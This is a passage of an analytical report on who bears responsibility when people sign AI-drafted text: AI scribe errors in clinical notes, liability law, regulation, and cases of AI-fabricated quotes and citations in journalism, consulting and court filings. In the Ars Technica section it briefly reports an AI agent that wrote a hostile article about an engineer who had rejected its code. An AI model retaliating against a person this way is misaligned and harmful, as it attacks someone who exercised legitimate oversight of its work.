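In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 doctors at a Californian health system who volunteered to try a scribe in the summer of 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes in two months, and the doctors rated 356 of them. They found that 18% of these drafts left out information and 11.5% included made-up information. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One of these drafts wrongly recorded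 that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious. At that rate, a GP who sees 26 patients a day would get more than one such draft daily. The true number could be higher because the doctors rated the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and would not have noticed if a draft left out something they had also forgotten.

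The vendor also recorded how much the doctors edited. In the 960 notes with usable data, they changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The doctors may still have read the notes they didn't change. They had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful reader could have left many more than 15% unchanged.

The differences between doctors are harder to explain. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialties differ, and some doctors care more about style, but a gap this large could also mean that some barely read their drafts. Taylor and colleagues had not yet compared the editing data with the ratings, so they could not show whether the doctors who edited least also missed the most. Word counts are also a crude measure, since correcting a dangerous dose may take only one word.

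Other evidence suggests that doctors who do edit pay attention to the facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 edited notes from another Californian hospital. About 40% of the edits concerned tests, procedures or orders, 27% concerned medicines, and 7% concerned language or style. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 milligrams. The sample included only edited notes, so the study can't show how often clinicians signed drafts unchanged, or which errors they missed.

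In the British survey, 141 of the 1,003 GPs used a scribe. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes and 16% said a tenth or fewer. Errors came up often or always for 32%, and 14% considered the errors they saw significant or worse. GPs most often reported problems when several patients or carers were in the room or when the patient had a complex history, and notes from these consultations presumably take the longest to check.

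These GPs were early adopters, and the survey relied on their own accounts. Use has grown quickly since then. *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, from the University of Edinburgh, puts the share of British GPs who have used a scribe at about 40%. Doctors who adopt a scribe because their practice expects it may check less carefully than those who chose to use one.

### Errors that patients found

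Sometimes the patient catches the mistake. Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, collected 44 accounts of scribes from the public. In *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (Healthwatch England, 2026), a patient who was also a healthcare professional describes finding a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

Stanciuc describes further cases from Healthwatch. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking the antidepressant Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In a third case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

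The 44 accounts show that some errors remain after a clinician signs the note, but they can't show how common these errors are, because people with a complaint are more likely to write in. Patients are better placed to find these errors than Stanciuc suggests in calling them the least equipped to do so. They were in the room, know whether anyone mentioned Prozac, and have only one note to read. But they may not recognise a wrong dose or a misused medical term, and they can't correct a note they never see.

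Healthwatch also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. Of those who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of anyone using a scribe. Many of those appointments will not have involved one, but when a scribe is used, a patient who doesn't know about it has less reason to look for its mistakes. In the same poll, 69% would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the result.

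### The transcriptionist's share

In an older dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, the share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% in the software's transcripts to 7.8% after the doctor signed. Transcriptionists accounted for 88% of that improvement before the doctors saw the notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite the two figures as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, but they don't mention the transcriptionists.

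An AI scribe removes that step. If the doctors had received the software's transcripts directly and still corrected 47% of the faulty ones, about 73 of the 217 signed notes would have contained a significant error, instead of 17. The real figure would probably have been lower, since raw transcripts contain more obvious mistakes. Modern scribes also make different mistakes from the dictation software of 2016, so this rough calculation doesn't predict their error rate.

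Some of the doctors in that study evidently didn't read their notes closely. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours, by which time the doctor's memory of the patient would have begun to fade. Zhou and colleagues warned that moving all the editing to clinicians could increase errors if they lacked the time to review their notes.

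A few services keep another person in the process. O'Kane and colleagues describe one in which human scribes reviewed the AI drafts, and a standard measure of doctors' output rose by 12.1%. Most studies of AI scribes measure only doctors' time, so they can't show how many human scribes or transcriptionists hospitals have let go.

### Notes that doctors write themselves

A fair comparison has to include the errors doctors make without AI. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports a survey about NHS records in general, many of which were written without an AI scribe. Doctors forget things, copy old text into new notes and use templates that may not fit the patient. In an earlier study, Zhou and colleagues found 0.45 errors per 100 words in notes clinicians typed, compared with 0.3 in the signed dictated notes.

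People also leave a lot out of notes. In a nursing study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, the notes omitted half of the patient problems that nurses had discussed aloud. Direct comparisons suggest that AI is less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to invent it or add irrelevant detail. In one vendor's comparison, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. The doctors' figure is surprising. Some doctors probably did write things that nobody had said, but some reviewers may also have mistaken inferences for inventions.

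In the largest test on identical cases, human notes scored higher than AI notes on every aspect of quality, Fox and colleagues report. Thirty raters compared notes by eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers without knowing who had written which. The test used only five cases, all in primary care, and the note-takers may have been less rushed than a doctor at the end of a clinic.

Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI scribes produce more or fewer errors than clinicians, and the evidence supports that caution. But even if the number of errors were the same, the doctor signing the note would be responsible for finding mistakes made by somebody else's software, such as a missing allergy, rather than for mistakes she made herself.

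### Where the saved minutes go

The strongest case for scribes is that they reduce work many doctors dislike. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. The clinicians mostly chose whether to adopt one, so adopters and non-adopters may have differed in other ways.

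Randomised trials also found that some scribes reduced the time spent on notes. In a trial with 66 practitioners, a scribe cut this time by about 22 minutes a day and reduced exhaustion. Another trial compared two products among 238 doctors. One product cut time in notes by 9.5% relative to usual care, while the other made no statistically significant difference.

Doctors value this relief. In the British survey, 80% of users said scribes reduced their documentation time, and 70% said scribes reduced their mental effort during consultations. In the largest multi-site American survey that O'Kane and colleagues discuss, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Many such surveys lack a control group, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

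Patients may also get more attention. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 American emergency departments. Patients gave 82.0% of doctors the top rating for listening when the doctor had used a scribe, and 76.6% otherwise. The doctors decided when to use the scribe and may have chosen easier visits. The AI-assisted notes were also about half as likely to contain text copied from an older note, which makes them more accurate if the old text was out of date.

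What happens to the saved time is much less clear. Clinicians in the large American study saw 0.49 more patients a week after adopting a scribe. A clinician with 32 hours of scheduled appointments a week would save about 64 minutes, and half a visit might take 15 of those minutes. So extra visits don't seem to have used most of the saved time in that study. The time clinicians spent on records outside scheduled hours also didn't change significantly.

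There is little sign that doctors spend the time on more careful review. In the emergency departments, Kashiouris and colleagues measured how long clinicians spent editing a note after the first draft. The same clinician spent about as long revising an AI draft as revising her own, with a median difference of ten seconds. One might expect the AI draft to take longer, because a clinician already knows what is in a note she has just written herself.

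Managers could still use the time saved for more appointments. Healthwatch mentions a study of nine health services in London in which scribes shortened appointments and allowed staff to see more patients. This helps people on a waiting list, but every extra patient adds a note to check. In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, 26 notes take nearly two hours a day, and two more appointments add nine minutes. Haimovich and Fazel advise services not to automatically fill the saved time with appointments before they understand the effect on safety and workload.

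### When a signed note harms a patient

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The scribe's draft lists no allergies, and the doctor signs it unread. Two months later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care. This case is realistic because errors and omissions about allergies and medicines were the largest group in Fox and colleagues' census.

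To win a malpractice claim, she generally has to prove four things:

1. The doctor owed her a duty of care.
2. The doctor fell below the standard expected of a competent doctor.
3. This failure caused her injury.
4. The injury did her real harm.

A doctor is responsible for a clinical note even when software wrote it. In its guidance, NHS England tells people who use scribes to check each note before adding it to the record, and makes them responsible for keeping the record correct. If a draft gets an allergy wrong, the doctor who heard about the allergy could spot the error in seconds.

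Causation may be harder to prove because the colleague should have asked about allergies before prescribing, and the doctor's lawyer will point that out. A court can find both of them careless and divide the damages. If a pharmacist had noticed the allergy in an older record and stopped the prescription, there would have been no injury and probably no claim, even though the note would have been just as wrong.

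It is also uncertain how carefully a doctor must read a long draft to count as competent. In England, under Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Since Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), judges can reject a practice that has no logical basis. American courts have traditionally let doctors' customs set the standard of care, though they did not let custom set it for the tugboat owners without radios. If most doctors came to sign after a quick glance, it could therefore become harder to call that negligent. Official guidance that requires a proper check would support a finding of negligence.

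A surviving recording of the conversation would settle what the patient said about penicillin. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, warns doctors that lawyers, auditors and patients have begun to read AI-drafted notes closely. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient's legal fight to get the recording of an online appointment. A recording can also protect a doctor, for instance by proving that she gave a warning the scribe left out.

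### The hospital, the practice and the vendor

If the doctor is an employee, the hospital normally pays for her negligence. The hospital can also be negligent, for example if it bought an AI scribe without testing it or scheduled appointments so tightly that nobody could check the notes. Like a claim over a newspaper's staffing, such a claim could succeed even if the doctor is not found negligent.

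But more than half of the GPs using scribes in the British survey were partners or principals, who usually share ownership of the practice. A partner may have helped choose the scribe and can influence how long appointments last. If she leaves herself no time to check her notes, she is much less of a moral crumple zone than a salaried doctor whose schedule somebody else set.

The vendor is likely to cite its contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A scribe vendor could rely on a similar clause that makes the clinician responsible for the final note. A patient's lawyer might answer that recording an examination that never took place isn't a medical decision, and that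 no doctor asked the software to do it.

A contract can also move the cost in the other direction. If a clinic signs an indemnification clause, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, it may have to pay for claims against its vendor. In October 2026, the American Medical Association objected to vendors' use of these clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a site for doctors' commentary, argues that vendors could disclaim all liability when their software only scheduled appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment.

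In November the association went further and called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance, and hospitals and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when doctors have to use a particular product. This would shift more of the liability to the people who choose the software.

The shield would do little for the doctor in the penicillin case, because using a scribe as intended includes checking the draft, and a doctor who signs without reading hasn't done that. A doctor who read the note and missed a subtle omission would have a better claim to protection. Courts would still have to decide, as they do now, how much checking was enough. The association represents doctors, and the shield would leave some patients with only a vendor to sue, so legislators have reason to insist on the insurance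 as well.

Malpractice insurers have begun to address the subject too, as in Indigo's *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice*. They usually advise doctors to read each note soon after the visit, correct it before signing, and find out how long the vendor keeps the recording. This is sensible, but it leaves the work to the doctor without freeing any time in her schedule to do it.

No court has yet tested most of this for scribes. In *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, Brady (2026) reported no public malpractice cases tied to them as of September 2026. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer whom Brady interviewed, cautioned that this doesn't mean there are none. Hospitals often settle claims privately, and an injury may come to light long after the consultation. Scribes have also spread so recently that many claims would not have reached a court yet.

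### Exempt because somebody checks

Regulators rely on the signer as well. Fox and colleagues explain that the regulator in Great Britain does not class a scribe that summarises consultations as a medical device, because a clinician reviews the summary. Vendors can therefore sell such a scribe without passing the safety and effectiveness tests required for medical devices. In January 2026 NHS England published a list of the first 19 suppliers, which had self-certified that they met its core requirements, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes were in use in England by the end of August.

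Other countries regulate scribes differently. Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes the conversation. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration was still collecting comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices.

Green's objection to human oversight of government algorithms also applies to the British position, which doesn't require anyone to show that the doctor's check works. A vendor with a faulty scribe can therefore avoid device regulation by relying on doctors to check the notes, though they may have two minutes for each one.

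NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, and to audit their own notes regularly. The audits could be valuable if they compare signed notes with recordings. The supplier's rate is much less useful without a common standard for calculating it, because Fox and colleagues greatly changed their own rate by changing one instruction.

The exemption will also become harder to defend as scribes do more. Healthwatch notes that some already draft hospital discharge letters or prompt staff to arrange tests. A doctor can check a summary against her memory of the conversation, but that memory won't help her judge whether the software should have suggested a different test.

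### A notice that review removes

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a clinic that sends a patient an AI-generated message about their clinical information to say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human healthcare provider. The clinic can leave out both if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. A summary or letter that an AI scribe drafts for the patient counts as a message to the patient, but a note for the medical file may not.

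AB 3030 resembles the European exception for news that an editor has reviewed, but it doesn't define how thorough the review must be. The law's purpose is reasonable, since a message that a doctor has carefully corrected can fairly be called the doctor's own. In the experiment with faulty replies to patients, though, more than a third of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Under the law, a doctor who read such a draft and missed the error could send it without the notice telling the patient that AI had written it.

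## Who has been blamed when signed AI drafts were wrong

There was no public malpractice case over an AI scribe as of September 2026, so the record of who takes the blame comes mostly from cases involving newspapers, a consulting firm and lawyers who filed invented citations. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts that the blame will stop at an individual, and that this individual will have had little control over what went wrong. The public cases fit the first prediction better than the second.

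### A reading list that nobody checked

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". Only five of the 15 books it recommended exist, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had compiled the guide with AI in February for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had printed the same guide three days before the Sun-Times.

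Buscaglia took the blame at once. He told NPR that the mistake was "on me 100 percent" and told the Inquirer that he should have taken more time. King Features stopped working with him and said he had not disclosed his use of AI. He is a weak example of a moral crumple zone, because he chose to rely on AI and could have looked up 15 titles in a few minutes.

The Sun-Times would probably have printed the list even without its staff cuts. A vice-president of the company that owns the paper told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the guide and that, historically, the company had not reviewed the inserts it bought (404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). Poynter reported that the paper expected to save $4.2 million from buyouts, and that those leaving included the editorial page editor and two other editorial writers.

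The circulation department staff had the least control. Mariotti's *Why Did No One at the Chicago Sun-Times Read a Fake, AI-Created Book List?* quotes Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, as saying that they had selected and inserted the guide and had trusted King Features to supply accurate work. Nobody seems to have given them the job of checking it. But Bell did not leave the blame with them. According to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*, she also called it unacceptable that the paper had not told readers the guide came from outside its newsroom, and she did not charge subscribers for that day's premium edition.

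PEN America reports that the Sun-Times then promised to hold licensed editorial content to its own journalistic standards. That addresses the missing review, but someone now has to read 64 pages that nobody read before, in a newsroom that has just lost several editors and writers.

### Two invented quotations

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent had then produced a hostile article about him. The Ars Technica article included quotes from Shambaugh that he had never said. The site took it down two days later and fired its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

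Edwards publicly accepted responsibility. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* recounts that he was ill with flu, first tried to use Claude to collect material from the source, and ended up with quotations that ChatGPT had made up. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called this "a serious failure of our standards" and said that it had breached a written policy. Ars Technica also reviewed its recent work and found no further problems.

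Edwards had more control than most people in Elish's cases. He covered AI for a living, and searching the source for each quotation would have exposed the fakes. His illness partly excuses him, but how much depends on whether he could have handed the story to someone else, which isn't publicly known. The article had a second author, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), and presumably an editor who signed off on it. The editor's workload and what they checked don't appear to be public.

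On 14 April 2026 the New York Times published an invented quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, called politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented its summary as a quotation. The article ran in print on page A7, and the quotation stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. In the correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the Times faulted the reporter for not checking the tool's output.

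The correction did not need to name the reporter because it appeared at the bottom of an article with her byline. She was the Times's Canada bureau chief, a senior journalist who could presumably have found the speech. The Times also requires editors to review any use of generative AI, but the sentence assigning fault mentions only the reporter. The Times doesn't appear to have announced any discipline. It later sent all its freelancers a reminder of its AI rules, which Pugliese published in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. The Times described the reminder as periodic, so it may have had nothing to do with the quotation. If it was a response, it was sent to the wrong group, because the bureau chief was not a freelancer.

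In both newsrooms, public blame fell on the person who had used the tool, and the editor who approved the article received little of it. Journalists seem to expect something similar. In interviews for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), six participants assigned responsibility for AI errors to a human author or editor, though mostly in hypothetical cases. One thought management was responsible, because no organisation can employ 15,000 people to double-check what AI writes. That participant made an exception for employees who were negligent or had not followed the approval procedure.

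That exception could cover most cases. When a false quotation gets through, somebody has usually skipped a check, so an employer with a written procedure can nearly always find an employee who didn't follow it. The employer has little reason to ask whether the employee had time to follow it.

### A refund without a culprit

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report came out on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

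Both Deloitte and its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), missed the errors. A welfare academic noticed them and contacted a journalist. The journalist's enquiry prompted a senior official to demand an answer from Deloitte by the end of the day, according to correspondence released by DEWR.

According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, which is roughly 22%. It apologised to the head of the department in a letter written on behalf of the whole Australian firm (Deloitte, 2025). Neither side appears to have publicly blamed an individual employee, though Deloitte may have disciplined someone privately.

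The contract probably explains much of the difference between Deloitte's case and the two quotation cases. Deloitte's client had paid for the report, could ask for a refund and might not hire the firm again. Newspaper readers have no comparable power over a publisher. Deloitte had also sold the report under its own name, so it would have been odd to blame an individual consultant, when answering to the government, for not checking the footnotes.

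### When the rule picks the signer

Lawyers in American federal courts have long answered for what they file. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every court paper. By presenting it, she certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as she can tell after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. The rule makes no exception for text that another person or an AI tool wrote.

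In Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges could use Rule 11, as it then stood, to punish only the individual who signed, not the lawyer's firm. A 1993 amendment reversed this, and a firm is now jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. The official notes to the 1983 version of the rule list the time available to the signer among the factors that affect what counts as a reasonable inquiry. Most newsroom policies make no such allowance for editors. A lack of time seldom excuses citing an invented case, however, because a lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists.

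The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline. One lawyer did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief, which cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge asked for the decisions, the lawyers supplied copies that ChatGPT had also invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on both lawyers and their firm, largely because they had stood by the fakes instead of correcting them.

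Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, runs that database, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It has grown by about five cases a day since mid-May, when it listed 1,455, though some of the additions will be older decisions.

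Most of the American entries concern people who represented themselves in court, but 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill counts 14 of these for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and in some of the others the judge just issued a warning. Where an entry records a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

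Judges do sometimes hold supervisors and firms responsible, although Vaquill's breakdown doesn't show how often. In Lnu v. Blanche, in June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The American Bar Association's guidance also tells lawyers who manage others to set clear policies on AI, so a court can ask whether they did so as well as who signed.

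A lawyer can also try to blame a subordinate. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer falsely told the court that a legal intern was responsible for his invented citations. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

The case most like an overloaded editor's comes from a federal court in Delaware. The local counsel, a lawyer admitted to that court who files what lawyers from elsewhere have often written, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. He may have avoided a fine because he had little time or because he was candid. In Fletcher v. Experian (2026), another federal court said it would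 probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

Judges are becoming less willing to excuse lawyers for inexperience with AI. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course, and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks is no longer an excuse. Some courts also specify what filers must check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires them to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

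Errors in a signed AI draft can also harm people other than the signer. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, which can hurt a client who never saw the brief.

### Where the blame stopped

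| Case | Blamed in public | Penalty for an individual | What the organisation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-Times reading list | The freelancer, then the newspaper | Lost his work with King Features | Did not charge subscribers; promised to apply its standards to licensed content |
| Ars Technica quotations | The reporter | Dismissal | Retracted the article, apologised and reviewed recent work |
| New York Times quotation | The reporter | None announced | Corrected the article |
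| Deloitte report | The firm | None announced | Apologised and refunded about 22% |
| Mata v. Avianca | Two lawyers and their firm | Joint liability for $5,000 | Shared the penalty |
| Delaware brief | Three lawyers | $3,000 sanctions for two of them | Nothing reported |

Blame went beyond the individual in the Deloitte, Mata and Sun-Times cases. Deloitte's client wanted its money back, the judge in Mata could apply a rule that covers firms, and the Sun-Times had to explain tens of pages of AI-generated text that no employee had written. In the two quotation cases, each publisher investigated its own mistake and wrote the note telling readers who was at fault. An organisation in that position may honestly describe the error as a reporter's lapse, because that is the part it can see most easily.

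No AI company appears to have paid anything in any of these cases. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". In United States v. Farris (2026), the lawyer named his tool, CoCounsel, which its maker sells specifically for legal research. The appeals court said that the risk of errors remains even when a tool comes from a trusted provider. A 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found that such specialised tools invented or misstated material in 17% to 33% of cases. A lawyer who buys a product marketed as more reliable therefore still has the same duty to check its output, and has little prospect of blaming the seller.

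These cases give Elish's idea only modest support. The freelancer, the reporters and the lawyers in Mata had real control, because they could have caught their errors with a simple search. The Sun-Times circulation staff and the Delaware lawyer come closer to her description, but there is no sign that the staff lost anything, and the lawyer was not fined.

However, the sample is badly skewed because it includes only errors that became public, and a dismissal or a humiliating correction makes that much more likely. The list of newsroom mistakes that Tobitt (2026) keeps for Press Gazette in *AI in journalism* also consists of the main cases that came to light. Invented citations in court filings are easier to find because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look them up, but Charlotin warns that his database does not cover all of them.

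More importantly, the sample includes almost no cases in which an employer chooses the tool and an editor has to approve its drafts against a quota, the arrangement most likely to produce a moral crumple zone. McClatchy's papers work somewhat like this, but the errors that have surfaced there are small. For example, the Sacramento Bee's AI-assisted evening roundups have mixed up the days of the week, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. National news outlets don't cover the editor who approved such an error, or any reprimand that followed.

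### More blame for the same mistake

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides what happened and every participant judges it. Their weakness is that nobody's job or money is at stake.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of Elish's claim. Its four studies gave about 1,800 participants a scenario in which a two-member team at a bank made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. The scenario gave no reason to think that either member was more at fault. Some participants were told the team was two people, and others that it was a person and an AI. Participants rated one human member's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

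When participants judged someone else, they gave a person who worked with another person 51 to 55 points, and a person who worked with an AI 64 to 66. When they imagined being that person themselves, the ratings were 41 to 48 with a human partner and 48 to 59 with an AI. The second result is surprising, since people usually look for ways to blame someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise, so they saw its human partner as the one making the decisions.

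The study's predictions were not registered in advance, and a loan team works differently from an editor with a queue of drafts. But the comparison is clean because the person did exactly the same thing in both versions. If the result carries over to editing, an employer that replaces a junior writer with a model increases the signer's share of the blame by around ten points, even if she checks just as carefully as before.

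In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a chatbot that leaked a manuscript. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again, to see where the AI's share would go.

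Three participants started with the same split of 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it in proportion to the existing shares, which gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third settled on 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user.

Among the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on all of the AI's share in 71, or 73%. That figure overstates the problem because it includes anyone who simply spread the AI's share in proportion. By the stricter measure, which counts only shifts beyond the proportional split, the victim or the user took extra blame in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27%. Some of those participants might have changed their minds on a second attempt anyway, and no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on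 the list. The users in these cases were also not signing off on text. Still, the result gives an editor some reason to worry about how a jury will assign blame once it hears that the model cannot be a defendant.

People who oversee a machine don't seem to blame its maker more when the machine leaves them less choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 participants supervised a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. For some participants, an AI narrowed the six possible actions to four, two or one. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be.

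### Jurors and the radiologist's second look

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a professional disagrees with an AI. In a 2025 study, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan, which in one case was bleeding in the brain (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

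| What the jurors heard about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors heard how often it misses things | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case. People blamed him slightly less when the AI had missed it too, and much more when the AI had found it. This is partly fair, since a doctor who ignores a correct warning had a better chance to avoid the error. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people also tend to assume AI is always right, which would explain why hearing about its errors made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

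The same pattern appears when doctors choose a treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults and with German doctors, who stood in for the medical experts that German courts appoint. The patient received either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

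Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the treatment. Among the Americans, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the unusual dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. In both cases, the doctor scored about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed. The effect is small, but it gives a doctor who expects a lawsuit a slight reason to follow the AI's recommendation.

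An editor who approves a false quotation from an AI has also followed the machine, but doing so did not help the New York Times reporter. The difference is probably that a treatment is a matter of judgement, on which an AI's opinion might count for something, while anyone can check whether a politician used a word. The finding about warnings applies more directly to newsrooms. If a second model flags a sentence as doubtful and the editor approves it anyway, the publisher has a record of the warning, much like the scan on which the AI found the bleed. An editor who dismisses dozens of false alarms a day may eventually dismiss a correct one too, and have to explain why.

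How the professional did the work also affects blame. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care if he had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% if he had looked twice. The researchers didn't examine why, according to Penn State, but the obvious explanation is that a second look suggests he took care and formed his own opinion.

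Jurors are right to give credit for care, but they heard only that the second look took place. A hospital would prove that with a log entry, even if the second look was nominal. It could therefore require two readings without giving radiologists more time, and might get much of the protection in court with very little benefit to patients.

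## Ways to match a signer's responsibility to what they can check

A second reading that is logged but never done may protect the hospital, but it doesn't help the patient. An employer can help the signer check more of what she signs by giving her fewer drafts, quicker ways to check them, or reliable information about what she misses. The employer can also take over part of her responsibility. Other industries have tried several of these remedies, mostly without language models.

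### A limit on drafts per person

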